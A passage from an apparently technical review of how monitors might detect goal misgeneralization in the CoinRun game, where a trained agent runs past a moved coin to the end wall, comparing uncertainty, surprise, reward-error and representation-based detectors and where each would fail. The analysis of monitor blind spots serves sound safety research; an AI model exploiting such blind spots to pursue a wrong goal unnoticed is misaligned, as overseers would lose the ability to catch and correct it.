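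The benchmark, however, trains its CoinRun agent on the easy version of the game and tests it on the hard version, which makes the levels more difficult but doesn't separate the coin from the wall. An agent that meets a jump it can't manage may well be unsure of its next action, and an action-based signal could detect that uncertainty. In the moved-coin levels, the agent can make every jump but still misses the coin. Danesh and colleagues suggest that simple signals often suffice when a change mainly affects the agent's behaviour rather than the environment's appearance.

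Their way of choosing thresholds also favours signals that detect a lack of skill. On the training levels, they let a deliberately undertrained agent ask the fully trained agent for help, and they kept the threshold that worked best. An undertrained agent presumably fails because it plays badly, so this procedure doesn't test whether a threshold can detect a competent agent with the wrong goal. Even for the change in difficulty, CoinRun was one of two games where choosing the threshold on the actual test levels notably improved the results.

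There are also reasons to be cautious about Deep SVDD's poor results. Danesh and colleagues ran it with a software library's default settings, without tuning. In their main text, the agent correctly hands over control when an observation lies far from the centre, but in their appendix it does so when the anomaly score is below the threshold. The appendix may simply be misworded, but if the code did the same, the agent would have asked for help in the most familiar situations.

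The benchmark therefore supports using random asking as a baseline for any proposed detector. It leaves the result on moved coins unreplicated.

### Policies trained on the test levels

To see how much better a signal could do, Trinh and colleagues also used PPO to train two policies directly on the moved-coin levels. At each step, these policies chose whether to use the weak agent's action or the expert's. They served as an upper benchmark, which the paper calls a skyline. The policies aren't realistic safeguards, because a designer who had the test levels could train the agent on them.

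One policy received the game image, and the other the weak agent's latent representation. Both did far better than every other method, including asking at random. They also did better than the expert playing alone, so the expert was not a perfect player, and some of the gain may have come from surviving difficult terrain rather than from finding coins.

The image policy asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and on 0% when it was absent. Random asking at a rate of 10% makes about as many requests while the coin is present, but it also makes them when the coin is absent. The image therefore contains enough information to time requests well, so the image version of Deep SVDD failed for a reason other than missing information. Training on the test levels gave the policy a reward that made the coin worth looking for, and Deep SVDD had no such reward.

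The latent policy, by contrast, queried the expert on 6.1% of steps with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. Many coins in its training levels lay on ledges, so querying the expert about jumps there was a good way to collect coins without locating them.

Danesh and colleagues found a similar advantage for images. They trained policies on the test versions of their 19 environments. In 15 of them, policies that received the raw observation did better than those that received only the agent's internal features or action outputs. The difference was small in the grid worlds, where observations are simple enough for the internal features to preserve most of the relevant information.

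### Does the agent represent the coin?

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all. If so, no signal based on that state or on the agent's actions could have detected the coin. Their best evidence is the latent policy, which came to rely on ledges even though it had a strong incentive to use the coin and the coin was useful to the image policy.

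The percentages alone don't establish the conclusion. If the latent policy requested help near ledges and coins often lay on ledges, it should have requested help at least as often when a coin was present, but it did so less than half as often. Frames with and without a coin probably differ in other ways, such as how far into the level they occur. Trinh and colleagues don't report the cleaner test from the previous section, erasing the coin from a frame and checking whether the detector's input changes.

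Trinh and colleagues also examined only the penultimate layer, and a network can compute something in an early layer and discard it later. They report no linear probes on any layer. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a fact, such as "a coin is visible", from a layer's numbers, and it is a standard way to find out what the layer contains.

Hilton and colleagues studied another CoinRun agent and found that a feature in the third of its five convolutional (image-processing) layers responded strongly to coins. They had trained the agent with PPO for about 2 billion steps, ten times as long as Langosco and colleagues trained theirs, with the coin always at the end of the level. When researchers later ran the same trained network on levels with moved coins, it also ignored the coin and ran to the end. Those levels came from the slightly different Procgen version of the game,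 so the coin's position was not the only change. Still, a network can have a coin detector in a middle layer and run past the coin.

There is even some evidence that the coin can affect the last layers. The critic in Hilton and colleagues' agent raised its estimate from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network misclassified a yellow-brown background shape next to a wall as a coin. The network computes this estimate directly from its penultimate layer, so the numbers in that layer must have changed. This shows only that something resembling a coin beside a wall affected that layer, and a coin on its own might not.

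Hilton and colleagues also show how hard it is to prove that a network doesn't represent an object. After they removed their network's feature for buzzsaws, one of the game's obstacles, the agent failed 12.76% of levels because of buzzsaws, up from 0.37%. But when they made the buzzsaws invisible to the original network, it failed 32.20%. The edited agent must therefore still have been detecting some buzzsaws by other means. A search that finds no coin feature could also have missed one.

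*Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) gives Trinh and colleagues some indirect support. It reports that linear probes did worse on the internal features of PPO agents that had played Atari games for 50 million frames than on other representations, and that their performance was poor. The paper calls this result preliminary, and the games did not include CoinRun.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Trinh and colleagues draw. The penultimate layer of their agent did not represent the coin in a form that Deep SVDD detected or that the latent policy learned to use. An earlier layer may still have represented it, but no one has tested a detector on that layer with moved coins.

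### What the critic valued

The critic's estimate of future reward is another possible signal. If it jumped or fell when a misplaced coin appeared, a monitor could raise an alarm before the agent passed it. Langosco and colleagues tested how the critic responds to the coin, though not to build a detector. They compared its average estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

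An alarm based on the critic's estimate would therefore probably not have gone off when the coin came into view. This is an inference from the measured lack of an average effect, and an average can hide occasional responses, such as the three-point rise that Hilton and colleagues saw in a different network.

Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which show how strongly a small change in each pixel would affect the critic's estimate. The maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, and sometimes highlighted enemies and buzzsaws too. Langosco and colleagues caution that the coin might still affect the critic's estimate somewhat, and that it is often hard to tell from such maps whether an object raises or lowers the estimate.

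Hilton and colleagues explain why the training data doesn't determine how much the coin contributes to the critic's estimate. Suppose the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of the level comes into view. The critic could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. Both versions are equally accurate as long as the coin and the wall appear together. When a coin appears alone, the first version's estimate rises by 1 point and the second's by 3. If the estimate depended only on the wall, a coin alone would not change it, and Langosco and colleagues' measurements come closest to this case.

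### Could disagreement between the actor and the critic raise the alarm?

Langosco and colleagues' test with a permeable end wall showed that the actor and the critic can learn different proxies. The character passed through the wall all 114 times it got that far, but in a typical episode the critic's value estimate peaked just to the left of the wall. An actor that followed the critic's estimate would have stopped there or come back.

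A monitor could try to use this conflict. Because the critic doesn't rank the available actions, the monitor would have to compare its estimates before and after each move:

$$D_t=V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1}).$$

Here $V(s_t)$ is the critic's estimate at step $t$. A run of positive values means that the actor keeps moving to states with lower estimates. Langosco and colleagues did not build such an alarm, but their results suggest when it would fire.

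When the coin comes into view in the middle of a level, the actor runs right, towards the wall, where the critic's estimate is highest. The two agree, so the alarm doesn't fire. They still agree at a solid wall, because the actor keeps pushing right and the character stays where the estimate is highest. The estimate falls only if the character passes through the wall, and by then the agent is long past the coin. This alarm would therefore probably never fire in the standard CoinRun test, where the wall is solid.

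The alarm might do better with a different critic. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned to value the coin correctly. In that case, the critic's value estimate would rise as the agent approached the coin and fall after the agent passed it. The alarm would fire mid-level, but no earlier than one step after the agent passed the coin, which is a lead time of −1. To raise the alarm sooner, the monitor would have to predict where the next action leads before the agent takes it.

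Such an alarm would also have to tolerate ordinary errors by the critic. Hilton and colleagues saw their critic's estimate drop from 94% to 85% for a single step because the critic mistook the agent's own character for a buzzsaw. Waiting for several drops in a row would filter out such errors, but it wouldn't help if the image-processing layers shared by the actor and the critic discarded information about the coin. Neither part could then respond to the coin, so it couldn't cause their outputs to conflict.

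## Would surprise at the next observation or reward have done better?

Trinh and colleagues tried signals that measured how unsure the agent was or how unusual a single observation looked. A monitor could instead learn how the game behaves, predict what will follow each action and raise an alarm when the prediction fails. It might react to a coin that doesn't affect the agent's choice of action.

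Four detectors show how surprise at the next observation or reward could work as a signal, but none was tested on a moved goal in the paper that introduced it. We therefore have to infer how they would behave in CoinRun from how they work.

### How the detectors measure surprise

Most of these detectors work on transitions. A transition consists of a state, the agent's action there and the state that follows.

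Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, used DreamerV2, an agent that learns a compact simulation of its environment, called a world model. At step $t$, the model summarises the past as $h_t$ and turns the current image $x_t$ into a code $z_t$. It estimates this code once from the history alone and once from the history and the image together. The surprise is the KL divergence between the two estimates, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The detector raises an alarm when

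$$\mathrm{KL}[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_t)] > \mathrm{KL}[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0)]-\mathrm{KL}[p(z_t|h_t,x_t)\,\|\,p(z_t|h_0,x_t)],$$

where $h_0$ is an empty history. The right-hand side measures how much the image helps on its own. Suppose that the surprise is 2 and the right-hand side is 10 − 3 = 7, so there is no alarm. An unfamiliar image might raise the surprise to 6 and reduce the right-hand side to 10 − 9 = 1, which would trigger one. Nobody has to choose a threshold, because the limit moves with the model's own estimates.

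In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) trained five conditional variational autoencoders, models that compress an input and rebuild it with the help of extra information. Here the input was the next state and the extra information was the previous one. Large errors in the rebuilt state suggest an unfamiliar transition. The team set the error threshold by ranking errors from the training environment and choosing one by its rank, a method called conformal prediction.

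Prashant and colleagues describe this as a guarantee on the share of unfamiliar transitions that the detector catches, but the ranking contains only ordinary transitions. For a guaranteed rate of 95%, their algorithm sets a threshold that 95% of ordinary errors exceed and raises an alarm when all five errors exceed that threshold. If the five errors were independent, 77% of ordinary steps would trigger an alarm. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed rate brings a high false positive rate.

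DEXTER doesn't predict the next state. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, designed it to compute statistics of the last ten values of each state variable, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between successive values. An isolation forest then scores these statistics. It splits the data at random points, and a window that few splits can separate from the rest counts as anomalous. DEXTER averages the scores over all the variables. A second version, DEXTER+C, accumulates evidence:

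$$S_t=\max(0,\;S_{t-1}+A_t-\bar A).$$

Here $A_t$ is the current score and $\bar A$ is its average during training. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ crosses a threshold, so a small but lasting change can trigger it.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, trained one model to predict the next state from the current one and another to recover the current state from the next. Both also receive the action. Their detector, ACTI, takes the difference between the two log-likelihoods,

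$$i_t=\log q_f(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)-\log q_r(s_t|s_{t+1},a_t),$$

and counts how many standard deviations it lies from its usual value at that step of an episode. It then averages the result over the last 20 steps. Mittag and colleagues hoped that transitions which are merely hard to predict would trouble both models equally and cancel out.

### What the tests covered

The table lists the changes each paper tested. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. The rows can't be compared with one another because the environments and the sizes of the changes differ.

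| Detector | Changes tested | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Jammed door, added lava, invisible or missing objects, reversed actions, altered bodies, sensor noise | False positive rate of about 1% or less; AUROC from 0.51 to above 0.99 |
| Conditional autoencoders | Gravity, wind, mass, length, motor strength, disturbed actions | AUROC of 0.73 to 0.81 on these changes; 0.76 to 0.88 with rarely visited states included |
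| DEXTER | Noise that becomes correlated over time; disturbed actions, changed mass, outside forces | AUROC of 0.51 to 0.99 on correlated noise; 0.55 to 0.76 on the other changes |
| ACTI | Sensor noise, missing readings, shifted readings, stuck controls | Average AUROC of 0.958; average delay of 11.1 steps |

Mittag and colleagues also ran DEXTER on their own tests, where it had an average AUROC of 0.905 and took 46.4 steps to raise an alarm. Removing ACTI's backward model made no significant difference to its AUROC and made it about two steps faster, so they recommend using only the forward model.

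Almost all of these changes persist once they begin, but a moved coin is in view for only a short stretch of the level. Nasvytis and colleagues compared DEXTER with PEDM, an ensemble of networks that predicts the next state, and gave both the same rule for accumulating evidence. When strong noise in a pole-balancing task became correlated from one step to the next, DEXTER took about 15 steps to raise the alarm and PEDM about 199. When a large constant error disturbed the agent's actions, PEDM took about 1 step and DEXTER about 53. An event as brief as the coin's appearance probably favours one-step prediction such as PEDM's.

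### When the coin scrolls into view

Running the same level twice with the same random numbers, once with the coin at the end and once with it in the middle, would help show how a detector behaves. If the agent ignores the coin, the frames are identical except where the coin is visible in only one of the runs. Any difference between the detector's scores for the two runs must then come from the coin.

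Mittag and colleagues used paired runs because many scores drift as an episode goes on. When they labelled the later part of undisturbed episodes as abnormal, 8 of their 15 detectors, including ACTI and PEDM, appeared to detect a change that hadn't happened. A CoinRun test without paired runs could produce the same kind of false detection at the end wall, which always comes late in the level.

In the moved-coin run, the coin enters the frame at the right-hand edge, where the model also predicts the terrain poorly because it is new in every level. A large prediction error may mean that something is abnormal or only that it was hard to predict, as Mittag and colleagues point out. Suppose the view scrolls by two pixels per step and the coin is five pixels wide and high. Each step brings in 128 new pixels, of which the coin fills at most 10. If the model usually gets about 60 of the new pixels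 wrong, give or take 20, an extra 10 errors won't stand out from the normal variation.

The observations just after the coin enters the frame could give a clearer signal. In training, the coin appeared slightly before the end wall, so a good model that saw the coin would confidently predict the wall. With the coin in the middle of a level, more open ground would appear instead. If 110 of the 128 new pixels were wrong, the error would be 2.5 standard deviations above normal, and the agent would still be well short of the coin.

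This is a transition detector's best chance in CoinRun, but it depends on the model having learned to use the coin as a cue, and nobody has tested whether a model would. The signal would also be brief, because once the coin is in view, it moves left predictably as the character runs right.

Averaging would probably hide a single surprising step. If ordinary errors follow a bell curve, their average distance from the mean is about 0.8 standard deviations, so one step at 2.5 would raise ACTI's 20-step average by less than 0.1. In tests with medium-strength changes, shortening the averaging window from 20 steps to 1 cut the detection delay from 6.2 steps to 2.2 but also lowered the AUROC from 0.969 to 0.929.

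ACTI's backward model wouldn't help with the terrain. New ground enters on the right and old ground leaves on the left, so the forward and backward models would make errors on different pixels, and these errors wouldn't cancel at each step. False alarms are also a problem, since 5% of ordinary steps triggered an alarm at ACTI's threshold. Even if these alarms came in blocks of 20 steps, about 40% of ordinary 200-frame levels would contain one.

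DEXTER scores each variable separately, so it has the same weakness as the detector that scored the coin and the wall separately. Nasvytis and colleagues leave features that span several variables to future work. DEXTER is also slow. In tests by Mittag and colleagues, it needed up to 117 milliseconds per step for 128 variables. If the time grew in proportion to the number of variables, a CoinRun frame, which has 12,288 numbers, would take about 11 seconds.

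The closest measured case comes from Zollicoffer and colleagues, who added lava around the goal of a six-by-six grid world. The world-model detector reacted an average of 0.11 steps after the lava came into view, although its AUROC was only 0.73. A new object can therefore trigger a prompt alarm. But the coin in CoinRun was already familiar, and CoinRun's terrain is much harder to predict than that of the small grid.

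### When the agent runs past the coin

Running past the coin breaks none of the rules a transition model learns. The character moves and jumps as before, and the coin slides across the screen like any other object. Once the coin leaves the frame, the paired runs are identical again, so a detector that uses only the latest transition would give them identical scores. A detector with memory might retain some information about the coin for a while, but it would get no new evidence until the wall appears.

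This is also true of a very accurate model. Surprise measures errors in predicting what happens next, so the model could predict every frame correctly while the actor pursued the wrong goal and missed the coin.

### When the level doesn't end at the wall

The strongest surprise probably comes at the wall, where every successful training run ended. DreamerV2 has outputs that predict the reward and whether the episode will continue. If it predicts a 95% chance that the level will end at the next step and the level continues, the surprise is $-\log_2 0.05$, or about 4.3 bits. If the model kept making the same prediction, ten steps at the wall would add up to 43 bits. Zollicoffer and colleagues' alarm uses only the image code, so it would need an added check on these two outputs.

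A test with a disabled goal comes close to this situation. Zollicoffer and colleagues switched off an agent's usual goal in a grid world, so the episode continued after the agent reached it. Their detector's accuracy at flagging contact with the disabled goal was only 0.49. The agent had always crossed the map in one direction, so the world model had little training data from the far side of the door, and the detector flagged that side instead. Training from both sides of the map raised accuracy to 0.91.

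The CoinRun agent also travels in one direction. If it turned back at the wall, a detector might react to the unfamiliar movement instead of the missing coin. ACTI would have trouble too, because it requires the usual score for each step number. CoinRun levels vary in length, so at step 150 one character may be at the wall while another is still in the middle of a level. If the agent stays at the wall longer than any ordinary run lasts, ACTI has no usual score to compare with.

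A model that predicts the end of a level would probably give a clear novelty signal at the wall. But this signal, like those based on the agent's choice of action, would come only after the agent had passed the coin.

### When the agent touches the coin by accident

If the agent bumps into the misplaced coin, a monitor could compare the reward with a prediction:

$$e_t=r_t-\hat r_t.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward received and $\hat r_t$ the reward predicted. The size of the error depends on what the reward model learned.

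| Event | Reward received | Error if the model relies on the wall | Error if the model relies on the coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching the coin mid-level | 10 | +10 | 0 |
| Reaching the wall without a coin | 0 | −10 | 0 |

A model that gave half the credit to each would be off by 5 in both cases. A reward in the middle of a level was new, but an early ending alone is weaker evidence because deaths also ended training levels early.

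This alarm wouldn't react to a new background colour or a moved lamp, because neither changes the reward. Within one level, it comes too late to help. But if the reward model relied on the wall, the first moved-coin level would usually trigger it, because unless the agent dies first, it either touches the coin or reaches the wall. If it touched the coin, the alarm would come before the agent had missed one. A supervisor could then stop the agent before the next level.

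The main weakness, shown in the last column of the table, is that a reward model that had correctly learned to rely on the coin would make no prediction errors. The alarm would not go off, even if the actor kept running past the coin. To catch the failure, the monitor would have to detect that the agent was getting less reward than usual.

Either check requires someone to observe the reward after training. That is easy in CoinRun, where the game registers every coin, but harder when the reward comes from human judgement. When Mittag and colleagues altered only the reward, none of their transition scores changed, because those scores don't take the reward as input. A simple detector that did use the reward had an AUROC of 0.51 for the smallest changes and 0.96 for the largest. Zollicoffer and colleagues chose not to use reward because many actions may pass between one reward and the next,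 and the damage may be done by then.

### Testing the coin on purpose

All of these detectors can use only the observations and rewards that the agent's behaviour produces. Sontakke, Iota and colleagues (2021) point out in *GalilAI* that an agent can miss a change in its environment if its policy never leads it to the part that changed. A CoinRun agent that runs past the coin never observes what happens when it touches a coin away from the wall.

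Their remedy is to let the agent experiment. Suppose a robot arm can't lift a block. The block may be heavy, which the robot knows from training, or a motor may be broken, which is new. GalilAI first gathers the training environments that look most like the present one, such as those with heavy blocks. It then searches for a sequence of actions $a_{0:T}$ that splits the resulting observations into two distinct groups, $C_1$ and $C_2$:

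$$\max_{a_{0:T}}\Big[\min_{o\in C_1,\,o'\in C_2}d(o,o')-\max_{o,p\in C_1}d(o,p)-\max_{o',p'\in C_2}d(o',p')\Big].$$

The first term is the smallest distance between the groups, and the other two are the largest distances within each group. If the current environment is in a group by itself, GalilAI flags a change in something that stayed constant in training.

In simulation, GalilAI learned to let a robot fall freely, which tests gravity regardless of the robot's mass. It also learned headstands, which test the robot's mass without the friction of sliding along the ground. Sontakke and colleagues ran each test with ten random seeds. In tests that changed how often a simulated robot hand received observations, GalilAI detected every change and raised no false alarms. It did poorly on small changes, such as gravity close to its usual value or, for two of the robots, a body mass 20% above or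 below normal.

The coin's position beside the wall is the kind of constant that GalilAI is designed to check. The obvious experiment in CoinRun is to touch the misplaced coin to see whether the level ends. GalilAI compares observations, not rewards, but a level that stops early would look different from one that continues. Touching the coin would also complete the task, so the experiment would be useful even if it revealed nothing. The same kind of experiment would be risky in a game where touching the wrong object is harmful.

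The comparison would be harder in CoinRun than in the robot simulations. A sequence of jumps that reaches the coin in one level may send the character into an enemy in another, so a level could end up in its own group just because of its layout. The monitor would need training levels with nearly the same terrain, or copies of the current level in which it could move the coin. The agent would also have to start the experiment before running past the coin, so something would first have to identify the coin as worth testing.

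## Which representation keeps the coin and the wall apart?

Every detector scores some representation of the game, such as the image itself or the agent's latent representation. A detector can't react to a coin that this representation leaves out, but a change in anything the representation keeps, such as the colour of the background, can raise the score.

Trinh and colleagues found no usable sign of the coin in their agent's latent representation, but a monitor doesn't have to use the agent's features. The table compares five representations. CoinRun experiments partly support the first two rows, and the other three are inferences from how each representation works.

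| Representation | Does a coin without a wall survive? | Which irrelevant changes survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | Yes, in under 1% of the image | All visible ones |
| Features trained for reward or action | Perhaps not, since the wall predicts reward equally well | Those that affect play, such as unusual ledges |
| Reconstruction features | Probably, if the model has room for small objects | Most large ones, especially backgrounds |
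| General pretrained vision features | Probably, if the network recognises such a small coin | Many, including backgrounds and drawing style |
| Named object features | Yes, if someone names the coin and the software finds it | Those that involve named objects |

### Pixels and reconstructions

Raw pixels keep all the information in a frame but don't weight it by importance. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, and a coin of 5 by 5 pixels changes 75 color values by 0.5 each. The squared distance between the frames with and without the coin is $75\times 0.5^2\approx 19$. A slight change of shade across 2,000 background pixels, which changes 6,000 values by 0.1 each, gives a squared distance of 60. A detector that compares whole images this way would react about three times as strongly to the shade as to the coin.

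A reconstruction model compresses each image into a short code and learns by redrawing the image from that code. *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) points out that large, static backgrounds dominate this kind of training. In the video game Hollow Knight, a world model called STORM redrew the background accurately but missed the boss the player has to fight. *TaskSense* (2026) also reports that agents do much worse when the objects that matter fill only a small part of the image.

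*StarWM* (2026) tries to fix this by focusing reconstruction on the regions that an attention mechanism selects. But its attention grid has only 8 by 8 cells, which can be too coarse for tiny objects. On a CoinRun image, each cell would cover 64 pixels, more than twice the area of the coin in the example.

CoinRun may be easier for a world model to capture than Hollow Knight. Zhang and colleagues note that standard world models capture the visually simple Atari games almost perfectly, and CoinRun's cartoon graphics are probably closer to Atari's than to Hollow Knight's.

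A model that redraws every training frame perfectly may still not represent the coin and the wall separately. The two always appeared together in training, so the model's code for a frame can save space by storing only where the level ends, and the model can draw both objects from that. Given a coin alone, such a model would have to leave out the coin or add a wall. The code would look ordinary, but the redrawn image would be wrong in one small area.

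A monitor should therefore check the reconstruction error patch by patch, as well as the code. In the example, a missing coin adds only about 0.0015 to the average squared error over the whole image, but about 0.1 to the average over an 8-by-8 patch. Nobody has tried this on CoinRun with moved coins.

### Why training for reward can erase a cue

An agent's features retain information that helps it choose actions or predict reward. When two cues give the same information, one is enough. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested what happens to the other. They trained classifiers on images of coloured, textured shapes in which two features, such as colour and shape, each predicted the label perfectly. They then froze each network and trained a linear decoder to read both features from its layers.

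After training, one feature was always much easier to decode than the other. Colour was easier than shape, and shape was easier than texture. The easier feature was the one that had also been easier to decode from an untrained network. The other feature was sometimes harder to decode after training than before, even though it predicted every label. *On the Limits of Learning Representations with Label-Based Supervision* (2017) had found a similar effect with two handwritten digits in one image. The better the network could learn from the left digit, the less it learned from the right one.

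In CoinRun, this probably favours the wall, which is much larger than the coin. That is an inference, since both papers studied classifiers rather than agents. Suppression was also sometimes only partial. Hermann and Lampinen could still decode a feature better than chance from networks trained on labels unrelated to it, and in one of their two network types it was easiest to decode before the final, fully connected layers. A detector on an earlier layer of the CoinRun agent might therefore do better than one on the penultimate layer.

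When Shah and colleagues spread the training coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of each level, their agent learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. The coin only had to appear often enough in places where running to the wall would miss it.

### Can a representation keep only what matters to reward?

Some methods train a representation to ignore everything that doesn't affect reward, which should remove false alarms about background colours. Many of them use bisimulation, which counts two states as similar if they lead to similar rewards and similar next states, however different they look. *Learning Task Belief Similarity with Latent Dynamics for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the distance between states $s_i$ and $s_j$ under a policy $\pi$ as

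$$d_\pi(s_i,s_j)=\lvert R^\pi_{s_i}-R^\pi_{s_j}\rvert+\gamma\,W_1(d_\pi)(P^\pi_{s_i},P^\pi_{s_j}).$$

The first term is the difference in reward. The second is the Wasserstein distance $W_1$ between the distributions $P$ of next states, scaled down by the discount $\gamma$. $W_1$ measures how far one distribution would have to move to match the other. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) explains that training usually adjusts the network until the distance between two latent representations matches the bisimulation distance, the sum of both terms.

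Training a representation to match distances between frames can't separate the coin from the wall if the training data don't distinguish them. One network could encode the distance to the coin and another the distance to the wall, and both could meet the training objective equally well on ordinary levels. Given a frame with the coin in the middle of a level, the first network would place it near frames from the end of a level, while the second would place it near frames showing empty ground.

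Even rewards from the moved-coin levels might not help, because the distance depends on what the agent does. Suppose the coin lies on a ledge and the agent runs past underneath. Compare each frame $x_t$ with the same frame without the coin, $x'_t$. The agent acts identically in both and earns nothing, so the reward term is zero and only the next frames matter. After $n$ steps,

$$d_\pi(x_t,x'_t)=\gamma^n\,d_\pi(x_{t+n},x'_{t+n}),$$

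which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. The method would classify the coin as irrelevant precisely because the agent never touches it.

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) argues that bisimulation suits a known reward better than one that may change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning* that the usual bisimulation distance misses some real differences between situations, and they revised it to compare state-action pairs. The revised distance might reveal the coin's value if the data included an action that touches a coin away from the wall, but CoinRun's training levels have no such coins.

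### Familiar backgrounds with no bird

Image classification offers better-controlled evidence on how spurious correlates affect novelty detection. In *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, Ming, Yin and Li used Waterbirds, a dataset of waterbirds and landbirds placed on water or land backgrounds. They varied the share $r$ of birds on the matching background, with values including $r=0.5$, where the background gives no information about the bird, and $r=0.9$. After training a classifier on the birds, they tested whether a detector could flag pictures of land or water with no bird.

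The table reports two measures, FPR95 and AUROC, as means and standard deviations over four runs. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts as familiar when its threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. FPR stands for "false positive rate", and familiar images count as the positives here, so a high FPR95 means the detector misses many unfamiliar images. AUROC is the ranking measure used earlier for the product photographs, and a value of 50% is no better than guessing. Both measures use a score based on the classifier's outputs. The last column is for iSUN, a set of unrelated scenes.

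| Correlation $r$ | FPR95, no bird | AUROC, no bird | FPR95, unrelated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.9% ± 12.4 | 88.5% ± 4.8 | 19.7% ± 10.7 |
| 0.7 | 74.2% ± 13.1 | 81.0% ± 4.5 | 43.2% ± 12.5 |
| 0.9 | 74.4% ± 12.5 | 79.8% ± 8.4 | 57.4% ± 15.5 |

The rise in FPR95 from 59.9% to 74.4% is weak evidence on its own. With four runs per setting, the 14.5-point difference has a standard error of about 8.8 points, so chance could explain it. Almost all of the rise came between 0.5 and 0.7. The evidence is stronger for unrelated scenes, where the rise is about four standard errors, and for ColorMNIST, a dataset of digits on coloured backgrounds, where FPR95 for unknown digits on familiar colours rose from 5.4% ± 1.8 to 30.5% ± 10.4.

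The detector missed 60% of the birdless images even when the background gave no information about the bird, so correlation can't be the only reason these images are hard to detect. The threshold was also lenient for CoinRun, where flagging 5% of familiar frames would cause ten false alarms in a 200-frame level.

Ming and colleagues also show mathematically how a classifier can be confident about an image without a bird. Suppose the two classes are equally common and the classifier has learned to use a direction $\mathbf p$ in the background features $\mathbf z_e$. For an image whose remaining features carry no information about the class, its probability for the first class is

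$$P(y=1)=\sigma(2\beta\,\mathbf p^\top\mathbf z_e),$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The right background can push this probability as close to 1 as one likes. In the experiment, the classifier labelled 93.9% of the birdless water scenes as waterbirds.

Scores based on internal features helped much more with unrelated images than with missing birds. At $r=0.7$, the classifier's highest class probability gave an FPR95 of 47.5% for unrelated images, averaged over three datasets. The Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from those typical of each class, reduced this to 0.8%. For missing birds, it reduced FPR95 only from 74.7% to 69.4%. The Gram score, which is based on which features are active together, lowered it to 58.3%. Its FPR95 was 4.3% on ColorMNIST, but it was barely better than the class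 probability on photographs of bald men, which were used to test a classifier trained to distinguish hair colours.

Five training methods designed to reduce reliance on backgrounds also made little difference. The best reduced FPR95 for missing birds from 74.2% to 70.8%, but results varied by more than 11 points between runs.

These results apply to CoinRun only by analogy, where the bird stands for the coin and the background for the wall.

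| Waterbirds | CoinRun | How Ming and colleagues treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | Coin beside the wall | Familiar |
| Water without a bird | Wall without a coin | Novel and hard to detect |
| Waterbird on land | Coin without a wall | Known class, so not novel |
| Indoor cat | Scene from an unrelated game | Novel and easier to detect |

Their hard case therefore corresponds to an alarm at the end wall, after the CoinRun agent has passed the coin. The useful alarm would have to flag a coin without a wall, which is the equivalent of a waterbird on land. They exclude that case because a good classifier should still recognise the bird, so we can't infer from their results how often a detector would miss it. The coin is also much smaller than a typical bird in these pictures, and it accompanied the wall in every training level, whereas the correlation in Waterbirds never exceeded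 0.9.

### Features from a network that never trained on the task

Later work suggests that training on the task was a large part of the problem. *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) froze the features of a network that had already learned general image features. At $r=0.9$, measuring the distance to the nearest training images gave an FPR95 of 4.8% for birdless backgrounds, while using the highest class probability with the same frozen features gave 87.9%. Fine-tuning the network on the bird images generally made detection worse, especially for scores based on features.

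This supports giving a monitor its own vision network instead of the agent's. But frozen features don't solve every case. On photographs of bald men, the best method had an FPR95 of 93.7% and an AUROC of 61.6%. Zohrabi and colleagues also tested on UrbanCars, a dataset where both the background and a second object usually match the type of car. When they removed the car but left the other two, distance to the nearest training images gave an FPR95 of 42.5%.

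The paper's method, SPROD, reduced this to 19.0%. It averages the features of each class, then looks for training images that lie closer to another class's average, such as waterbirds on land. It gives these exceptions their own averages and scores a new image by its distance to the nearest average. This deliberately makes unusual combinations look more familiar, which suits a classifier, but a CoinRun alarm would have to flag those combinations as unusual. CoinRun's training levels contain no such exceptions, so it is unknown how SPROD would score a coin without a wall.

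Detectors that use text have the same limitation. CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions, can compare an image with descriptions of the known classes. Zohrabi and colleagues report that MCM, a detector that uses this comparison, had an FPR95 of 5.9% on birdless backgrounds. In CoinRun, a coin should match the description "a coin" wherever it is, so such a detector would probably not flag anything when the coin came into view.

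### Familiar objects in unusual places

To give an early alarm, a detector must recognise the coin and then notice that it isn't in its usual company. Even the first step can fail. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, tested how well vision models recognise objects without their usual neighbours, such as a skateboard with a cat instead of a person. They scored how strongly two object types $i$ and $j$ go together by normalized pointwise mutual information,

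$$\mathrm{NPMI}(i,j)=\frac{\log\,[\,p(i,j)/p(i)p(j)\,]}{-\log p(i,j)},$$

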